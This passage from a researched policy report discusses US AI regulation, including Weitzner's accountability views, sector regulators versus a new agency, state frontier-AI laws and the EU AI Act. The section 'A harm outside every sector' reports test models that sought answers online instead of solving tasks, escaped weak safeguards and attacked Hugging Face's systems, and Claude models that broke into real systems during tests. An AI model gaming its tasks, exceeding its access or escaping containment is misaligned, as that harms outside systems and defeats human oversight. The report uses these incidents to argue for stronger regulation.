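Their evidence that AI can help less-skilled workers is fairly good. In one study they cite, an AI assistant raised customer service agents' productivity by about 14%, and new agents performed as well after three months as they previously had after ten. But this measures output, not pay, and an employer could respond by hiring fewer agents. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson returned to the subject in *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which considers nine policy directions, including antitrust enforcement and intellectual property rights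 in workers' expertise.

*Labeling AI-Generated Content* (Wittenberg, Epstein et al., 2023) advises governments and platforms to decide what a label is for before designing it. The goal might be to tell viewers how an image was made or to warn them that it may mislead. These goals call for different labels, because AI can produce harmless art, and people can mislead without AI by putting a real video in a false context. In a survey across five countries, people associated the term "AI-generated" with content made using AI, whether or not it was misleading, and "manipulated" with misleading content, whether or not AI had produced it.

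The labeling brief complicates the framework brief's call to mark all AI-generated images. It cites experiments in which the label "AI-generated" made people less likely to believe news headlines, including true ones. Labels may also make unlabeled fakes look more trustworthy. Voluntary disclosure won't catch the people most likely to deceive, and detection software makes mistakes. The brief presents cryptographic signatures that record where content came from as more promising, and suggests that governments could require companies to adopt a common standard.

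Direct evidence on AI labels was scarce in 2023. The same team later compared labels about process with labels about harm in *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025). A different group found that people who knew a message came from AI were no less persuaded by it, in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025). Accurately labeling a message's origin may therefore do little to protect people from manipulation.

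*How Policy Can Help Ensure the Proper Use of AI in K-12* (DiPaola, Salazar-Gómez et al., 2024), the brief on schools, proposes that the federal government fund research, develop standards for audits, help poorer districts buy AI systems, advise teachers and promote AI literacy. States and districts would still decide how to use AI in the classroom. The brief has six authors, including Abelson and Goldston. It is stricter on audits than the framework, requiring that independent third parties conduct them and saying that schools "should not be using unaudited AI systems." The authors think no reliable auditing system exists yet, so this would rule out most classroom AI until one is built. They recommend against using AI in ways that stop young children from learning to read and write for themselves. They also recommend against relying on software meant to detect AI-written homework, because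 it often wrongly flags students' work as AI-written.

### How the framework compares with Weitzner's accountability

The framework brief does not cite Weitzner or draw any connection to his work, so the comparison is this report's own. The two are clearly similar in that both rely on stated purposes, checks on use and legal consequences.

But Weitzner attaches purposes to data, while the framework brief attaches them to AI systems. In his tuberculosis example, the limits apply to any use of the phone records, even after XPhone passes them to the health agency. In the framework brief, the provider describes what an AI system is for. The schools brief comes closer to Weitzner's concern. DiPaola and colleagues worry that an AI tutor could collect a child's complete learning history, which the company could then sell for toy advertising. The tutor might do exactly what its provider promised,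 and the misuse would begin when the company sold the data.

The framework also applies earlier than Weitzner's after-the-fact enforcement. Before release, Huttenlocher and colleagues would add statements of purpose and, in some cases, audits and pilots. These steps help with harms that later penalties cannot undo.

Weitzner's approach does more to help an individual understand a decision about her. If Alice's prospective employer had used an AI hiring tool, an audit might show that the tool treated groups of applicants fairly on average without revealing why it rejected Alice. Under the credit-reporting law that Weitzner admired, a lender must cite the data behind a refusal. The framework brief expresses doubt that AI can meet that standard. It says accurate, understandable explanations of an AI system's results are "not currently possible and may never be," and asks only for some indication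 of which factors mattered.

Kim and colleagues propose requiring companies that use in-house models in regulated fields to keep copies of those models for a set period. An investigator could then test whether Alice's browsing history lowered her score, if the employer had also logged the model's inputs. The framework brief does not require such a log.

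## What has Weitzner said about AI rules, and can existing regulators do the job?

Weitzner set out his views on AI rules mainly in 2018 and 2019, before chatbots came into wide use. He wanted governments to apply existing laws to AI field by field, give enforcement agencies more expertise and authority, and hold companies that build AI tools accountable for the harm they cause. He appears to have said little in public about whether the United States needs an AI agency.

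### Existing law first

In May 2018, Weitzner debated Paul Nemitz at Columbia Law School. Nemitz, a senior European Commission official, had led work on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. In the Software Freedom Law Center's transcript, *AI and Big Data in Government Policy* (2018), Weitzner calls regulating AI "a bit of a misnomer" because, he argues, the real questions are about how people use it.

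Weitzner thought the US had been right to apply old laws to new internet services. His example was Spokeo, a website that rated potential employees. It drew on unusual sources of data, but the FTC still treated it as a credit reporting agency under the Fair Credit Reporting Act.

Weitzner also compared machine learning to statistics, where we expect the people who estimate a country's population to have training and use recognized methods. In 2018, engineers had no standard way to measure the accuracy of a computer vision system or predict when a self-driving car would next hit something, yet anyone could download the software to build such systems. He agreed with Nemitz that democracies should set standards for AI, but said it was much harder to know what they should be.

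They differed more over explanations. Nemitz said governments should not use AI for official decisions unless it can produce reasons, since a judge can't review a decision without them. Weitzner supported research on explanations but worried that they would end up like privacy notices, which companies must provide and almost nobody uses. "I care less about explanation and a lot more about accountability," he said. He wanted to know who bears the loss when a driverless car crashes. He thought the cost should fall on whoever can reduce the harm, and that explanations would follow once companies knew they would have to pay.

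This argument is persuasive for car crashes, which are easy to notice. It is weaker for someone who loses a job or is refused parole, because without an explanation she may never learn that the software made a mistake. Weitzner's partial answer was open audits of how a system affects society as a whole. He cited a proof by the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg that predictions of reoffending can't be fair in every sense when groups have different crime histories. Audits would let the public see and debate that trade-off.

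### The AI Policy Congress and the 2019 essay

On January 15, 2019, IPRI and another MIT group held the first MIT AI Policy Congress, with 25 speakers and separate panels on transportation, work, health care, criminal justice and national security. OECD experts also presented their draft principles for AI, according to MIT CSAIL's *AI Policy Congress*. Weitzner told The New York Times that government "has to play a role" if people are to trust AI, according to MIT News.

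His most specific suggestion concerned medical data. Tom Price, a former US health secretary, said that removing patients' identities was the key to using their records for research. MIT researchers in the audience replied that truly anonymous patient data are virtually impossible. Weitzner suggested agreeing on which uses of the data to permit and which to forbid, according to MIT News' *AI, the law, and our future*. His suggestion applied the central idea of "Information Accountability" to AI.

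A month later, Weitzner developed his position in an essay that the MIT Internet Policy Research Initiative dates to February 19, 2019. The German Marshall Fund published an almost identical version as *AI Tool Builders and Their Users*. He was responding to a Google paper that recommended relying on existing laws and self-regulation. He agreed that governments should not create "a whole new stand-alone field of regulation" for AI, but disagreed that existing rules were already controlling it.

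Weitzner gave two examples of failure. Courts were still using COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, after ProPublica journalists reported racial bias in its predictions. Facial recognition systems were much less accurate for women and people with darker skin, and Amazon blamed its users for the resulting errors. He concluded that existing agencies needed more technical expertise, better tools for testing AI, and enough legal authority to make companies act responsibly.

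He also opposed giving AI companies early protection from liability, although he had worked on the 1990s legislation that limited internet companies' liability for what their users post and still defended it in 2018. He argued that those limits suited the technology of the time and protected free speech, since a company that is liable for its users' posts has a strong reason to delete them. He thought it could be a good thing if liability led AI companies to block uses that they can't show to be safe. As a warning, he pointed to personal computers, saying that early liability limits had led software companies to invest far too little in security.

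Chatbots make the distinction harder to keep. They produce text that people read and use in their own speech, so a company worried about lawsuits could block a lot of harmless conversation along with dangerous advice.

### Can regulators check?

In the 2018 debate, Weitzner blamed weak enforcement for the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users. He said the FTC and European authorities already had the power to stop Facebook's practices but lacked the confidence to use it. He thought Facebook would have built proper controls if it had expected to be penalized for not having them.

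In the MIT CSAIL Alliances podcast *How companies can rebuild trust around data with Danny Weitzner*, apparently from 2024, Weitzner said that even the most powerful regulators have no reliable way to find out whether companies follow privacy rules. Facebook's contracts had limited what outside companies could do with its data, but Facebook couldn't tell whether those companies complied. The FTC was supervising Facebook at the time and fined it $5 billion only after the harm was done. If Weitzner is right, tougher officials and larger fines will not be enough.

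His proposed remedy is OTrace, a protocol that his MIT team was developing with financial firms. Suppose someone asks her bank to send records to a tax-preparation service. The terms she agreed to would travel with the records, and the service would report what it did with them. She could later check whether the service had used the records only for her taxes and then deleted them. Software could also flag unusual uses, much as a credit card company flags a strange purchase. OTrace has the same weakness as Weitzner's earlier systems, since a dishonest company could file false reports. But honest companies have a reason to want it. Firms told his team that before they can train AI models on their data, they need to know where the data came from and what they may do with it.

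Other research at the MIT Internet Policy Research Initiative aims to make rules easier to follow, including work on training models with encrypted data and on self-driving cars that can explain their actions.

### The 2025 CSAIL submission

In 2025, MIT CSAIL sent the US government recommendations for its AI Action Plan. IPRI helped, but the document presents the laboratory's views and doesn't show which parts, if any, Weitzner wrote. *AI action plan recommendations* calls for using existing sector rules "unless they prove insufficient for AI-specific risks." It also recommends giving enforcement agencies more resources and funding research on tools for measuring safety, bias and privacy, so that companies could comply more easily. It leaves open whether the country needs new laws.

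The submission is close to Weitzner's 2019 essay but more cautious. He wrote in the essay that existing law had already failed in two cases and that regulators needed adequate authority. The submission calls for resources and expertise but not new powers.

The submission also urges the government to aim for "Artificial Super Intelligence," which it defines as AI with deeper reasoning and an understanding of the physical world. It justifies more funding for basic research partly by claiming, wrongly, that growth in language models' performance and efficiency "is slowing down." METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, measures progress by how long skilled humans need for the tasks, mostly in software, that models complete half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that this length was doubling about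 every 3.6 months. It had risen from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours on newer and harder tasks. The claim about efficiency also did not fit an estimate cited in the submission itself, that better algorithms were doubling the effective computing power behind language models every eight months.

The submission used the mistaken claim to support research funding, so the mistake does not directly undermine the case for sector rules. But waiting to see whether existing rules "prove insufficient" is riskier when models improve this quickly.

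### Sector regulators or a new agency?

The best reason to rely on sector regulators is that they understand the harm. A medical regulator knows how dangerous a missed tumor is, and a banking regulator knows how lenders have disguised discrimination. Weitzner made a similar point in 2018, saying that health data and self-driving cars raise different questions even if the underlying technology is much the same. In an article excerpted by MIT News, his IPRI colleague R. David Edelman wrote that AI is a tool with countless uses and that governments should regulate those uses.

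Sector regulators can also act now. The FTC pursued Spokeo without a new statute, while Congress spent years failing to pass a general privacy law.

Rules that apply equally to people and machines can solve a problem without mentioning AI. At the 2019 congress, participants worried that insurers would use AI to predict who will get sick and refuse to cover them. The economist Jason Furman answered that the best protection was to stop insurers from denying care because of pre-existing conditions, as the Affordable Care Act did. An AI agency, by contrast, would have to decide what counts as AI, and the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) has called the term's broad and ambiguous definition a significant challenge for regulation.

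Supporters of a new agency can cite Weitzner's own examples. Judges consult COMPAS when sentencing, but no federal body approves sentencing software the way the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves medicines. Journalists exposed the problems with COMPAS, and computer science students exposed those with facial recognition. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, argues that enforcement after the fact depends on these discoveries. This approach leaves the hardest work to people with few resources, and victims whose cases attract less attention may get no remedy.

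Older laws that depend on a person's intent are also awkward to apply to software, as the framework brief acknowledged. Legislators could fix a particular law, or require courts to test sentencing software, without creating an agency for all AI. That is reasonable where the gap is known, but it doesn't help with a problem that nobody has noticed or that no existing agency has a reason to look for.

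Expertise is also scarce. A central agency could hire a small group of specialists and lend them to other regulators, while dozens of separate agencies would compete for the same people. Pooling would make better use of the available specialists, though it wouldn't add to their number. Europe's experience partly supports the case for pooling. Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?* reports that European AI offices have had trouble finding staff, and that staffing the local authorities is even harder.

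### A harm outside every sector

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing unreleased models on a set of cybersecurity problems. *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (MacCarthy and Beier, 2026) describes how the models looked for the answers online instead of solving the problems. The company's safeguards were too weak to keep them off the internet, and nobody was monitoring the models. They eventually got out and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four more cases, in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests. Testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

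No sector regulator was responsible for preventing this. OpenAI was not selling a medical device or making loans, and it had not yet released the models. If the models had broken into a hospital, health officials might have examined the hospital's security, but they would have had no obvious authority to inspect OpenAI's test environment. Computer-crime law is also a poor fit, because it mostly punishes people who break in intentionally.

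Weitzner's liability argument fits this case better because OpenAI both built the models and ran the test, so it could not blame a careless customer. A company that expects to pay for such damage has a reason to build stronger barriers. But a lawsuit comes after the damage, and the worst accidents could cost more than any company can pay.

MacCarthy and Beier add that competition weakens the incentive to be careful, since a company that slows down alone may permanently lose its position to a rival. They want policymakers to oversee the development of scientific protocols for AI research that would bind every company. They also acknowledge that a capable enough model might escape from even the best test environment that can be built today. A useful regulator would therefore need the power to forbid some experiments and set standards for the rest.

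The MIT physicist Max Tegmark has called for an "FDA for AI," as Cirrone (2026) reported in *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon*. An agency that only approved finished models would have missed the Hugging Face attack. But the FDA also oversees trials of experimental drugs before it approves them, which makes the comparison stronger.

These cases are good evidence for a specialized regulator of AI development, but not for taking medical AI away from the FDA or lending software away from banking regulators. MIT's framework brief describes a narrow agency that would handle only problems outside existing regulators' fields, which would suit these cases fairly well.

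### What the states require

Three states have begun to regulate the developers of the most capable models directly. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describe the main duties.

| State law | Takes effect | Main duties of large developers |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
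| New York, RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus annual independent audits from 2028 |

These laws apply whatever field a model's users work in, so they fill part of the gap between sectors. But they mostly require developers to write down their own precautions and report failures. A 72-hour reporting deadline could help other companies defend themselves after an escape, but it doesn't strengthen the test environment. The Illinois audits come closest to what Weitzner has asked for, because an outsider will check the company's conduct.

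The penalties may be too small to change much. New York's law covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and caps the fine for a first violation at $1 million, less than 0.2% of any covered developer's annual revenue.

Federal policy could limit what states do. A December 2025 executive order directed the FTC to explain when federal law overrides state laws that require changes to AI models' truthful outputs, according to NetChoice, a technology trade group that supports the order. That provision would not obviously affect safety frameworks, incident reports or audits, which don't dictate a model's outputs.

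### The European alternative

Nemitz wanted some basic AI rules that applied in every field. Weitzner replied that the Obama administration's privacy proposal had only filled the gaps between sector laws. He thought sector laws suited the US, though he understood why Europe preferred a single general law. In 2015, he and other American and European experts had tried to work across this difference in *Privacy Bridges*, a report that proposed practical cooperation on matters such as user controls and complaints without changing either side's legal system.

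The EU has since adopted the kind of general law that Nemitz favored. Its AI Act bans some uses, sets strict requirements for high-risk ones such as hiring, and leaves most low-risk uses largely to self-regulation. *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act* (2025) notes that legislators later added separate provisions on general-purpose AI, which do not fit this scheme. The Act also covers foreign companies that offer AI services in the EU, according to Oxford Law Blogs (2025). It entered into force in August 2024, and most of it was originally scheduled to apply from August 2, 2026.

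Weitzner appears to have said little publicly about the EU AI Act, but his earlier statements suggest he would have mixed feelings about it. The Act sorts most AI by use, as he recommended, but it is also the kind of stand-alone body of AI law he advised against in 2019. Members of the European Parliament have since moved somewhat closer to his position. According to The EU AI Act Newsletter, they argued in 2026 that the Act could impose lighter duties on products that sector laws already regulate.
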